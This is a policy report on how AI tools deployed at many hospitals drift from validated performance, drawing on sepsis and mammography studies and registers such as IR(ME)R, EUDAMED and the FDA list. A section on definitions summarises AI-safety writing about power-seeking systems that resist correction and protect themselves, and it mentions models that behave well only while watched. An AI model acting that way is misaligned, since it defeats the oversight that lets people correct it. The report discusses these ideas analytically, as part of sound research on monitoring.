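# Loss of control over AI deployed at many sites, and how regulators can detect and correct it

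## What it means to lose control of an AI system used in many places

An AI system often passes its tests once and is then used in dozens to thousands of places. Those places differ in their patients, roads, equipment, staff and software, all of which change over time. In this report, losing control of such a system means that nobody can tell how each copy behaves, keep it within the limits that testing supported, or correct it in time. This can happen without any dramatic event. Medicine has the richest record of the problem, because hospitals often learn later what was wrong with a patient and can compare that with what the software predicted.

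Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that predicts sepsis, the organ damage that can follow an infection. The model's second version gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, updates it every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when it passes a threshold. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems after each had switched on the new version. At the University of Michigan, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases but also flagged 17% of the patients who never developed sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, a threshold of 35 caught the same share of cases and flagged only 4% of the patients who never developed sepsis.

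Neither copy was broken, and both hospitals had tuned the model on their own past patients before using it. Michigan is a referral centre with complicated patients, and only 39% of its sepsis cases began in the emergency department, against 60% at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues think the model works better on infections that patients caught before arriving. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases fell in that period. The study left these cases out of its accuracy figures. If they are included, the threshold reported to catch 60% of cases at Michigan catches about 42%.

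According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were running the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still running the first. This study provides careful measurements for only four health systems.

### Validated behaviour, drift and loss of control

Validated behaviour is the performance a system showed in testing for a stated purpose, population and setting, and it is the basis for permission to use the system. The purpose, population and setting matter as much as the score. In Epic's own tests at three sites, the sepsis model had a probability of between 0.83 and 0.86 of giving a random patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a random patient without it. At Michigan the figure was 0.82, just below Epic's range. But this common summary measure ignores the threshold, so a hospital can't tell from it that thresholds of 14 and 35 might be equivalent.

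Drift is a departure from validated behaviour after deployment, whether the system changed or its surroundings did. Loss of control is the inability to know how deployed copies behave, to keep them within validated limits, or to correct them in time. Either can occur without the other. A hospital that notices its sepsis alerts getting worse and resets the threshold has seen drift but kept control. If nobody at a hospital checks its tool, the hospital has lost control even while the tool remains accurate, because it cannot tell how the tool is behaving.

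Three parties share the work of controlling an AI system. The maker is the company legally responsible for the system ("manufacturer" in medical device law, "provider" in the EU's AI Act). The deployer is the organisation that uses it at a site, such as a hospital or a city. The regulator is the public authority that sets and enforces the conditions for putting the system on the market.

### Drifting systems and resisting systems

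Much of the writing on AI uses "loss of control" to mean something else. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the term means that one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because it reserves the term for catastrophes, which need a different kind of emergency response. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) start with a wider definition, under which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They then narrow their study to power-seeking systems, which gather resources, protect themselves and resist interference because doing so helps with almost any goal. They exclude systems that are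 merely unpredictable, even though these meet the wider definition, because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from.

A hospital cannot lose control of a sepsis model in the narrow sense of the term, because the model has no goals to protect and the hospital can switch it off the same day.

Other definitions depend on what people are able to do, and under these the two senses overlap. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The paper itself starts from safety engineering, in which every system has safe bounds and a controller whose job is to keep it within them. If the system goes outside those bounds, the controller has lost control. This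 can happen even when each AI component works exactly as its developers trained it to, as in the hospital case.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, say that a controller needs, in practice, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. If one part fails, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and this can happen at levels of capability far below superintelligence. The definition nearest to the one adopted here comes from Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, who study coding agents inside AI companies. Under their definition, people have lost control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. The same definition can apply to AI that reads X-rays, with little change beyond replacing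 "changes to code" with "readings of X-rays".

Both sides use the word "drift", but with different meanings. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, list drift in a model's behaviour among seven warning signs, and they expect loss of control to emerge gradually. They mean that a general-purpose model's alignment with its developers' intentions weakens over successive deployments. They do not cover cases such as a radiology department starting to use a new type of scanner.

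The two senses of losing control differ in what prevents correction. A resisting AI is itself the obstacle, while a drifting one goes uncorrected because of ignorance, distance, contracts and delay. The two problems also need different remedies. A hospital cannot use a test for deception to learn whether its sepsis alerts work, and counting missed cases would not expose a model that behaves well only while someone is watching.

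Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, give some reason to doubt that one term should cover both. They found no agreed definition, and they propose three degrees based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A badly set sepsis model would probably count as a deviation, which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. They also worry that loose definitions will lead people to raise false alarms. However, their survey of older industries found the same words used for modest events, such as an aircraft leaving its intended flight path or a car departing from the line its driver meant to take. The glossary in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. That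 definition also fits ordinary machinery, although the document covers general-purpose AI and leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

The engineering sense of "loss of control" seems defensible so long as it stays strict. A tool that makes mistakes meets it only if the people responsible cannot see, limit or correct those mistakes.

### Kinds of drift

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) gives the view of an expert group convened by the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The group classifies drift by comparing two batches of data, where X is what goes into the model (such as an image, an age or a blood pressure) and y is what it predicts.

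In covariate drift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), differs between the batches. Rotalinti and colleagues imagine a tool that detects early signs of Alzheimer's disease from speech and was trained on native English speakers in one region. When used nationally, it flags healthy people with other accents and dialects as impaired. Covariate drift can also be harder to notice. The model may still rank patients in the right order while more of them cross the treatment threshold, so doctors treat more people even though no parameter has changed.

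Target drift is a change in P(y), how often the condition occurs. For example, the Covid-19 pandemic raised pneumonia rates sharply, but existing models had been trained on data from earlier years, when pneumonia was less common.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between input and outcome, P(y|X). *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies*, NHS guidance for organisations that adopt such tools, gives the example of software that diagnoses Covid-19 from symptoms. When a new variant causes different symptoms, the same cough and temperature point to a different diagnosis.

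These categories describe how the data changed but not who or what caused the change, which is often more useful to know when trying to fix the problem. Changed equipment is a common cause. Rotalinti and colleagues describe an evaluation by de Vries and colleagues of an AI system for breast screening. A minor software update to the mammography equipment changed how the images looked, and the recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, tripled. This is covariate drift, and the remedy was to reset the AI's decision threshold for the new scanner software.

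Staff can also change how they use a system. Doctors who act on sepsis alerts may order antibiotics and cultures earlier or more often. Researchers identify sepsis in the records partly from those orders, so an alert can prompt orders that later count as evidence that it was right. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own study but considered it limited, because sepsis rates stayed at their historical level and each hospital had only replaced an old alert with a new one. Staff can also rely on a system too much. In the Alzheimer's example, some clinicians trust the tool even when standard memory tests disagree with it.

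Real cases rarely fit only one category. Early treatment after an alert may simultaneously change the patient's physiology, the doctors' ordering habits and the link between the two. Rotalinti and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to determine how much each such cause contributes to a fall in performance. Measured performance can also change while the model's output stays the same. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that one model's accuracy and warning time varied substantially with the definition of sepsis used. A hospital that adopts a new definition could therefore record a sudden, sharp decline without any change in patient care.

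### Why a locked model can still drift

A locked model keeps the same parameters after release, so the same image always produces the same output, while an adaptive model keeps changing as new data arrive. Epic's sepsis model falls between the two because every health system in the study adjusted its copy to local records before turning it on.

Locking looks like a guarantee of constant performance. To see why it isn't one, write the locked model as a fixed function f that turns an input X into "flag" or "no flag". Then

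- sensitivity = P(f(X) = flag | condition present)
- specificity = P(f(X) = no flag | condition absent)

Locking keeps f fixed, but the mix of inputs from people with the condition can still change, and so can the mix from people without it. If a hospital begins to X-ray more patients in bed with portable machines, or its doctors start looking for smaller lung collapses, both probabilities can shift even though no parameter has changed.

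*ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, separates sensitivity and specificity, which describe how well a tool tells conditions apart across datasets, from measures of how reliable its answers are in a particular clinic. This distinction is sound when only the frequency of the condition differs between hospitals, but it weakens when the sick patients at one hospital have more severe or different forms of the condition than those at another. *ESR Essentials* also advises hospitals to test a tool on their own images even if it carries the CE mark, the conformity mark a device needs for sale in the EU.

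An adaptive model is attractive because it can, in principle, adjust to the conditions where it is used. But once it has adapted, the original test results no longer apply to the version in use, and 60 copies learning from 60 hospitals may become 60 different models.

### What many sites add

Every kind of drift described so far could occur at a single hospital with a single tool. Using a tool at many sites adds other difficulties, and the first is that its performance can differ between sites from the first day. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) ran one locked product at its factory threshold on records from four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, using patients who had also had a CT scan. For consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material, specificity ranged from 73% to 92%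 between hospitals. The share of patients who had the finding ranged from 5% to 28%. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a tool will start at its published performance.

Local settings widen the differences between sites. Two hospitals can run the same version of the same product with different thresholds and in effect have two different tools. Michigan and MetroHealth would be in this position if they both aimed to catch 60% of cases. Michigan was missing 40% of cases at a threshold of 14, and it would have missed more at MetroHealth's threshold of 35.

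A hospital may also have too few cases to measure the software's accuracy. The X-ray product did well overall on pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. But the sensitivity is based on only 21 patients with the condition, of whom the software found 19, and the margin of error runs from 71% to 97%. The four hospitals had 0 cases among 299 patients, 17 among 250, 1 among 312 and 3 among 79. The first hospital therefore cannot calculate a sensitivity, and the third can only get 0% or 100%.

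No single party handles all of the monitoring, decision-making and intervention. A hospital sees its patients and can switch off its copy of the model, but it usually cannot inspect or rewrite the model. The maker can rewrite it but does not see the patients. Regulators, as Rotalinti and colleagues describe them, do not usually monitor products continuously but enforce the maker's duty to do so. NHS guidance makes the developer legally responsible for a device's continuing safety and asks the adopting organisation to help, while noting that liability for harm has not been settled. Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to somebody. In this case, each party may believe it is doing its part while nobody can say how the model is performing at a particular hospital.

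Finally, copies that share their software also share its faults. Comparing sites can reveal that a changed scanner has altered the system's results at one of them, but it won't reveal a flawed update that the maker sends to every site on the same night, because the results change everywhere at once.

### An invented example: 60 hospitals

The following case is invented, to give the problem fixed numbers. A maker sells a locked chest X-ray tool that flags collapsed lungs. Testing put its sensitivity at 90% and its specificity at 95%. Sixty hospitals use it, each reads 20,000 images a year with it, and 1% of those images show a collapsed lung. If every copy performs exactly as validated, a year looks like this:

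| | One hospital | All 60 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Images read | 20,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Images with a collapsed lung | 200 | 12,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 10,800 |
| Missed by the tool | 20 | 1,200 |
| Images without the condition | 19,800 | 1,188,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 990 | 59,400 |
| Total flags | 1,170 | 70,200 |

Only 180 of one hospital's 1,170 flags are right, about 15%, even though the tool performs as its maker promised. Because the condition is rare, a small error rate among the many healthy patients produces more flags than a high success rate among the few sick ones.

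If an update cuts the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 80% at every site, each hospital's misses rise from 20 a year to 40. That is fewer than two extra misses a month, which a busy department could easily fail to notice. Across the 60 hospitals, the tool misses 1,200 more collapsed lungs a year, and patients depend on radiologists to find them without its help.

Suppose instead that the update never happened, and that one hospital opened a trauma unit which doubled the frequency of the condition to 2%. If the new cases are no harder to spot than the old, sensitivity and specificity do not change. The tool now misses 40 of 400 cases, the same number as after the faulty update, but the hospital gets 1,340 flags a year. A hospital with the faulty update gets 1,150, barely below the 1,170 it got before the update.

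## How far deployed systems have drifted, between sites and over time

Some studies of medical AI in use compare several sites over the same period, and others follow one site for months or years. A gap between sites can exist on the first day, and a hospital can find it by testing the tool on its own patients before relying on it. A change over time appears later, so even a careful test at the start cannot rule it out. Published accounts sometimes mix the two problems, which makes it harder to tell what would have prevented the failure.

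### Differences between sites

AI performance is fairly easy to compare in breast screening, because a programme invites women of similar ages, takes standard images and later learns who had cancer. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial product, iCAD's ProFound AI, on 22,673 stored mammograms from six sites of one Swiss programme. The product scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The sites used machines from three manufacturers, and the single threshold that worked best overall was 23.

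| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 |
| Sent by radiologists to joint review | 5.4% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| Median AI score | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Flagged by the AI at threshold 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity at threshold 23 | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Best threshold for this machine | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
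| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |

The AI flagged far fewer of the Philips images than of the others, although radiologists sent more of them to joint review. At the common threshold, it missed 12 of the 35 cancers in images from that machine. Differences between the women explain little of the gap, since Philips images still scored about 10 points lower than the rest after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and medical history. An iCAD executive told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

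Giving each machine its own threshold cut the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, but the AI still missed 8 of the 35 cancers on Philips machines. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using AI on some machines. The figures are imprecise because there were so few cancers, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on Philips machines with the new threshold runs from 60% to 90%. The researchers also tested each threshold on the same cases they used to choose it, so a real programme would probably do somewhat worse.

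Google's mammography AI gave more reassuring results. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by a team that includes Google researchers, using the records of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services. The team counted every cancer found within 39 months, a demanding standard. The AI flagged 54% of these cancers, against 44% for the first human reader, and correctly cleared 94.3% of the other women, against 95.2%. Its performance held up at all five services despite their different patients and working practices.

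However, the team had used older images to choose a separate threshold for each service. The study shows that the AI's ability to rank mammograms carried over between services, but not whether one threshold would have suited them all. The AI's recall rate also varied with the machine, from 6.3% of women on the older Lorad Selenia to 10.9% on the Selenia Dimensions, a newer model from Hologic.

Sepsis models have varied more. Epic released the first version of its model in 2018, and more than half of US hospitals eventually used it. The University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The model's AUROC, the probability of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without it, was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

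These results were much worse than Epic's own figures. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes part of the discrepancy to Epic's use of billing codes to identify sepsis during development. Hospitals bill differently, so the shortfall need not reflect any change over time.

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine networked hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients.

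Outside tests of the first version have produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The technology news outlet TechTarget reports an average of 0.65 from a Northwell Health review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. Such an average is a poor guide to performance at any one hospital. Part of the spread is probably because the researchers did not all define sepsis the same way.

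Wong and colleagues ran the second version at four health systems while the old version kept scoring the same patients in the background. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version had a higher AUROC at every site. But the new version's results still differed between sites: 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth.

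Which site looks best depends on the measure. Doctors and nurses mostly notice what share of flagged patients have sepsis. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, that share was 26% in Oregon and 20% at MetroHealth, even though the model ranked MetroHealth's patients more accurately. Sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients, so a larger share of alerts there were correct. The study measured each health system over a single period, ranging from two months at Emory to about 18 months in Oregon, and does not show whether performance changed during or after those periods.

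### Changes over time

The mammography software upgrade mentioned earlier, which tripled an AI tool's recall rate, shows how a deployed system's behaviour can change over time. According to *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance for UK hospitals from the Royal College of Radiologists, the recall rate at the breast screening site reached nearly 50% of all studies, which threatened to overwhelm staff with false alarms. Changes in contrast and image processing had caused the increase, and a new threshold set for the upgraded software brought the rate back to what clinicians expected.

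The evaluation behind this account tested Mia, a product from the British company Kheiron Medical Technologies, on stored images from 55,916 screening visits in the Grampian region of Scotland between April 2016 and March 2019. The live service did not use Mia, so the sudden rise in recalls affected no patients.

At its preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women. More than four-fifths of the visits preceded the upgrade, so the upgrade cannot be the main reason for that figure. The local machines were Hologic's Selenia Dimensions, and nobody had evaluated Mia on that machine before. Google's AI also recalled more women on the Selenia Dimensions than on its predecessor, which suggests that the newer machine's images can disrupt more than one company's product.

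Kheiron then used local images to set a new threshold, which exposed the effect of the software upgrade. Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8% to 13% on the old mammography software and from 24% to 39% on the new. The evidence that the upgrade caused the jump is unusually strong. Four machines received the upgrade on different dates, and the recall rate on each rose afterward. Mia did not change during the study, and the first human reader was about as accurate after the upgrade as before.

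The remedy was a separate threshold for each software version: 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it, on Mia's scale from 0 to 1. Mia would then have recalled 13.0% of women overall, still more than twice the first human reader's 5.4% and above the UK programme's limit of 9%. But it would have caught 91% of the cancers that screening found, against 86% for the first reader, and flagged 47 of 138 cancers found between screening rounds.

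The college's account therefore treats two problems as one. The preset threshold never suited the Scottish machines, and a test before use would have revealed that. A different threshold did suit them until the upgrade made it unsuitable, and only continued monitoring could have detected the change.

The college also describes a tool that measures lung nodules, small growths that may be early cancers, on chest CT scans. This time the update was to the AI software itself. Staff soon noticed discrepancies and ran an internal audit of scans that both versions had analysed. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, they differed enough on a nodule's size to change decisions about follow-up.

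This audit shows how much an update can change, but not whether the change was for the worse, because the college reports no comparison with a reference standard. The new version may have been more accurate than the old. Even if it was, a doctor comparing this year's scan with last year's could mistake a difference between versions for a growing nodule.

Kelly and colleagues found differences both between sites and over time when they connected Google's AI to 12 London screening sites, run by two services, in the winter of 2023–24. The AI read 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care. The team had set the AI's thresholds using images from about 2016. After two weeks, the AI was flagging 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%, respectively.

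The team raised the thresholds to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. In the following weeks, the AI recalled 6.7% at one service and 10.0% at the other, against 4.7% for the human readers at both. The first service therefore met the target, while the second was still 5.3 points above the human rate.

The researchers attribute the shift to changes over the roughly eight years between the two sets of images: the services installed newer machines, the readers became more selective, and the mix of cases changed. The study's data cannot show how much each contributed. Recall rates also swung from week to week, and the study included only 73 cancers. Kelly and colleagues say that eight weeks is too short to judge whether the AI is stable.

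A hospital's patient population can change faster than its equipment. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) tracked the first version of Epic's sepsis model through the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The share of patients who triggered alerts each day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first Covid-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many.

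The researchers did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The rise in alerts therefore shows that the burden on staff grew, but it is weaker evidence that the model had become less accurate.

Detecting slower changes requires longer records. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews several studies that followed models for years. One study used UK data from 2012 to 2019 to test five models that predict the risk of heart surgery, and found strong evidence that the models got worse as patients and the importance of different risk factors changed.

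Another study tracked, over nine years, seven models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The models ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, but their predicted risks matched the actual rates of injury less closely, a problem called calibration drift. If a model gives a group of patients a 20% risk and only 10% develop the condition, doctors who treat everyone above 15% will treat the whole group unnecessarily, even though the ranking is sound. Guan and colleagues cite similar findings for models that predict death within 30 days.

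### Systems that held steady

Some systems have kept working well without attention. Guan and colleagues tested four models that predict whether a patient arriving as an emergency will die in hospital. They used 1.83 million discharge records from the US state of Maryland, covering 2016 to 2018, and tracked the models over two and a half years. The models remained effective for more than a year after training and then declined gradually. A hospital that checked such a model once a year would probably have caught the decline before it did much damage.

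The Maryland researchers also found that standard testing did little to predict how long a model would keep working well. They used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other nine. Since all the parts come from the same period, a good result doesn't show how the model will perform in the next one. The data also end before the pandemic, so they cover a time when a sudden change was less likely.

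A Covid-19 tool held steady over a shorter time, with an AUROC that stayed near 0.70 for 19 weeks. This is encouraging because the disease, its treatment and the number of cases were all changing quickly. But a stable tool isn't necessarily a good one. An AUROC of 0.70 means that when the tool compares a patient who has the disease with one who doesn't, it ranks them in the wrong order about three times in ten.

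Google's mammography AI provides a longer test of a company's product. Its AUROC for individual breasts was 0.98 on the older images and again in the London deployment, although its recall rate had moved well outside the target. The kidney injury models' ranking of patients also remained steady while their risk estimates shifted. In both cases, the model still ranked people by how likely they were to be ill, but the score that should lead to action had changed, which a hospital tracking only the AUROC would miss.

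Changing the threshold does not always restore performance. On the Philips machine in Switzerland, a new threshold recovered only part of the lost sensitivity, and Epic's second sepsis model ranks patients noticeably better at some hospitals than at others. A new threshold cannot fix a poor ranking, because it only trades missed cases against false alarms.

### Why nobody knows how common drift is

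None of these studies shows what share of deployed systems drift in a given year. They measured different things, including recall rates, alerts, AUROCs and predicted risks, and a tripled recall rate can't be put on the same scale as a fall in AUROC. Researchers also chose the systems for convenience or because someone suspected a problem, rather than drawing a random sample from all the tools in use.

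The long studies also rarely cover commercial products. Researchers could follow the models for heart surgery, kidney injury and deaths in Maryland for years because the records already existed. They tested these models on stored data, with no doctor acting on the predictions. Studies of products that hospitals buy mostly cover weeks or months, or compare sites at one time. Much less is known about how such a product behaves over five years of daily use.

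Many products lack a baseline for measuring drift. Guan and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 commercial AI products for radiology that found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them. If a hospital has no independent results from the beginning and later finds poor performance, it cannot easily tell whether the product has declined or was never as good as its maker believed.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on how US hospitals govern AI. It concluded that continuous surveillance is underused, which is one reason for the shortage of evidence on drift. The review found 22 eligible studies, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by the end of 2025. That difference is less direct evidence of a lack of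 monitoring, because the review covered governance in general and required studies to meet several other conditions, so the 22 are not a count of monitored products.

Independent results can also arrive late. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. By the time the study of four health systems appeared in February 2026, hundreds of hospitals were using that version. Mammography products also receive regular updates, yet *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, published in January 2026, mentions only one earlier study that compared two successive versions of such a product. Results for one version may be a poor guide to how the next will perform, as the lung nodule case suggests.

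Publication bias further distorts the record. Researchers are more likely to publish a sudden tripling of the recall rate than a year of unchanged performance, which makes drift look more common than it is. Other pressures make it look less common. A maker has little commercial reason to publicise a decline in its own product, and a hospital may settle the matter privately with the maker. The lung nodule audit was internal, and few people outside the hospital would have heard of it if the college had not included it in its guidance.

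A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a tool, it has drifted at 50 of them, and 100 hospitals chosen at random monitor it. On average, 5 of the 100 will find drift and 95 will not. If all 5 publish their results, along with 5 of the 95, half of the published reports will describe drift, although the true rate is 5%. If only hospitals without drift publish, the published rate will be zero. In both cases, the tool will also have drifted undetected at an average of 45 hospitals that don't monitor it.

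## Recording what runs where and setting limits before use

Checking a tool for drift requires a list of the hospitals that run it and the version each one uses. If a maker finds that an update is faulty, the regulator needs that list the same day. Hospitals in Great Britain have had to keep part of such a list since October 2024, but only for software used with X-rays and other ionising radiation.

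### The five fields in UK law

In Britain, *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2000* (2000) required every organisation running an X-ray service to record each machine's manufacturer, model number, serial number, year of manufacture and year of installation. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) widened the definition of equipment to include software that "directly assists an operator in carrying out a clinical evaluation", which covers an AI tool that helps staff read a scan, and the inventory has five fields specifically for software.

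| Field | What a regulator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Software company | Find out who must investigate a fault, and who else buys from that company |
| Brand name | Find the hospitals that use one particular product |
| Current version | Separate hospitals that have a faulty update from those that don't |
| Year of original installation | See how long a hospital has relied on the product |
| Year the current version entered clinical use | Check whether a change in results could have followed an update |

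The version number is probably the most useful of the five. After an update like the one to the lung nodule tool, it would show which hospitals were running the new version.

The dates are less useful because the law requires only years. In Scotland, the mammography upgrade was linked to the jump in recalls because its dates were staggered, and recording only the years would have made that link harder to see. The fields also cover only the current version, so a hospital that overwrites the old entry loses the history it would need to explain an earlier change. Machines need a serial number or another unique identifier but software does not, so two copies of one product with different settings look identical in the inventory.

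Employers must show the inventory on request to the enforcing authority, which in England is the Care Quality Commission (CQC), but the regulations create no national list. The CQC's *IR(ME)R annual report 2024/25* (2025) reports 71 inspections under the radiation rules that year, 22 of them in diagnostic radiology. The CQC could ask every hospital for its inventory, but the faulty version would stay in use while the answers came in. A separate body, the MHRA, regulates the makers.

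The rules also apply to dental practices, as SDCEP's *Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (IRMER 2024)* notes. They do not cover MRI or ultrasound, which use no ionising radiation, or sepsis models, which work from patient records. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that departments also list AI devices that the rules do not cover.

### Four more fields

A fuller inventory would also record the local decision threshold. Without it, the sepsis models at Michigan and MetroHealth would be listed as the same version of the same product. The entry needs the date of each change and the name of whoever approved it.

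The second addition is the connected equipment, including the version of its image-processing software. If a problem like the one in Switzerland arose with one manufacturer's mammography machines, regulators could then directly identify the other hospitals that use the same AI with the same machine.

Hospitals should also record any foundation model (a large general-purpose model that companies adapt for many uses) that the product is built on. Two products from different companies may share one such model and inherit the same fault, and the company and brand fields would not show the connection. A hospital can record the model only if the maker discloses it. The FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices that incorporate foundation models.

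The last field describes the population served, such as the patients' ages and the departments that refer them. It is most useful next to the population in which the maker validated the tool, because a reader can then see any mismatch on one line.

Each extra field also creates work, and an out-of-date entry can mislead more than a blank one. The software could report its own version and threshold automatically, but someone at the hospital would still have to notice that a new children's clinic had started sending scans.

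### What existing registers can answer

The best-known register of medical AI is the FDA's list of authorised devices. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reported 1,614 devices on the list in September 2026. The list includes details such as the company, the device and the submission number, so it shows what a company may sell in the US. It does not record which hospitals bought the device or which version they run.

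The list isn't complete even for that purpose. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* explains that the FDA found the devices by searching for AI-related terms in authorisation summaries and device classifications, so a product whose summary never mentions AI may be missing. The FDA also updates the list irregularly. When MedTech Dive downloaded it on 11 May 2026, it had last been updated on 4 March.

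The EU's equivalent is EUDAMED, a database of all medical devices, with or without AI. The Austrian regulator BASG's page *EUDAMED* lists six modules: companies, devices, certificates, market surveillance, incidents and clinical studies. The first four became mandatory on 28 May 2026. Since then, makers have had to register a new model before first placing it on the market, according to Mondaq's *New medical device and IVD registration and transparency requirements to apply*. DNV's *EUDAMED mandatory use* gives 28 November 2026 as the final deadline for older devices.

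The incident module has no fixed date for becoming mandatory. Obelis' *EUDAMED becomes mandatory on 28 May 2026* says this will happen once officials declare the module functional. Obelis lists makers, their representatives, importers, study sponsors and companies that assemble device packs among those who must register, but not hospitals. EUDAMED can therefore identify a product and the company responsible for it, but not the places where it runs.

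The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI registry* comes closer to showing where AI is used. It covers tools in UK radiology and oncology departments, and the college started it because no single source showed which AI imaging tools the NHS was using. A hospital can use it to find others with the same product, for instance to ask about a problem. However, companies and NHS staff volunteer the entries, the college takes no responsibility for errors, and it last updated the registry on 30 April 2026. A hospital missing from the registry might still have the tool, so a regulator organising an urgent recall could not rely on the registry alone.

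| Register | Question it answers | Who supplies the entries |
|---|---|---|
| FDA list | Which AI devices may companies sell in the US? | The FDA, from its own authorisation records |
| EUDAMED | Which devices are on the EU market, and who is responsible for them? | Mainly makers and importers, by law |
| Royal College of Radiologists' registry | Which UK departments use this tool? | Companies and NHS staff, voluntarily |
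| Hospital's own inventory | Which version do we run? | The hospital, by law for radiation imaging in Great Britain |

Linking these registers would help more than enlarging any one of them. If every hospital inventory listed products by the identifiers their makers registered them under, a regulator could find the sites using a product in one search.

### Tools and uses that registers miss

A tool that a hospital builds for its own patients may never go on sale, so a register of products on the market need not include it. The British inventory rule should still apply if the tool helps staff read X-rays, since the definition covers any software that does so. But the first field in the inventory is for the software company, and here there isn't one. The hospital is both maker and deployer, so no outside company will notify it of faults.

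AI can also arrive as a feature inside larger software. A hospital may switch on a new function in its image viewer or record system without buying anything, and an inventory organised by brand may not show it. Some of these features fall outside medical device law. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that, under recent MHRA guidance, software that listens to consultations is not regulated as a medical device if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review, although a wrong summary can still mislead the next doctor who reads it.

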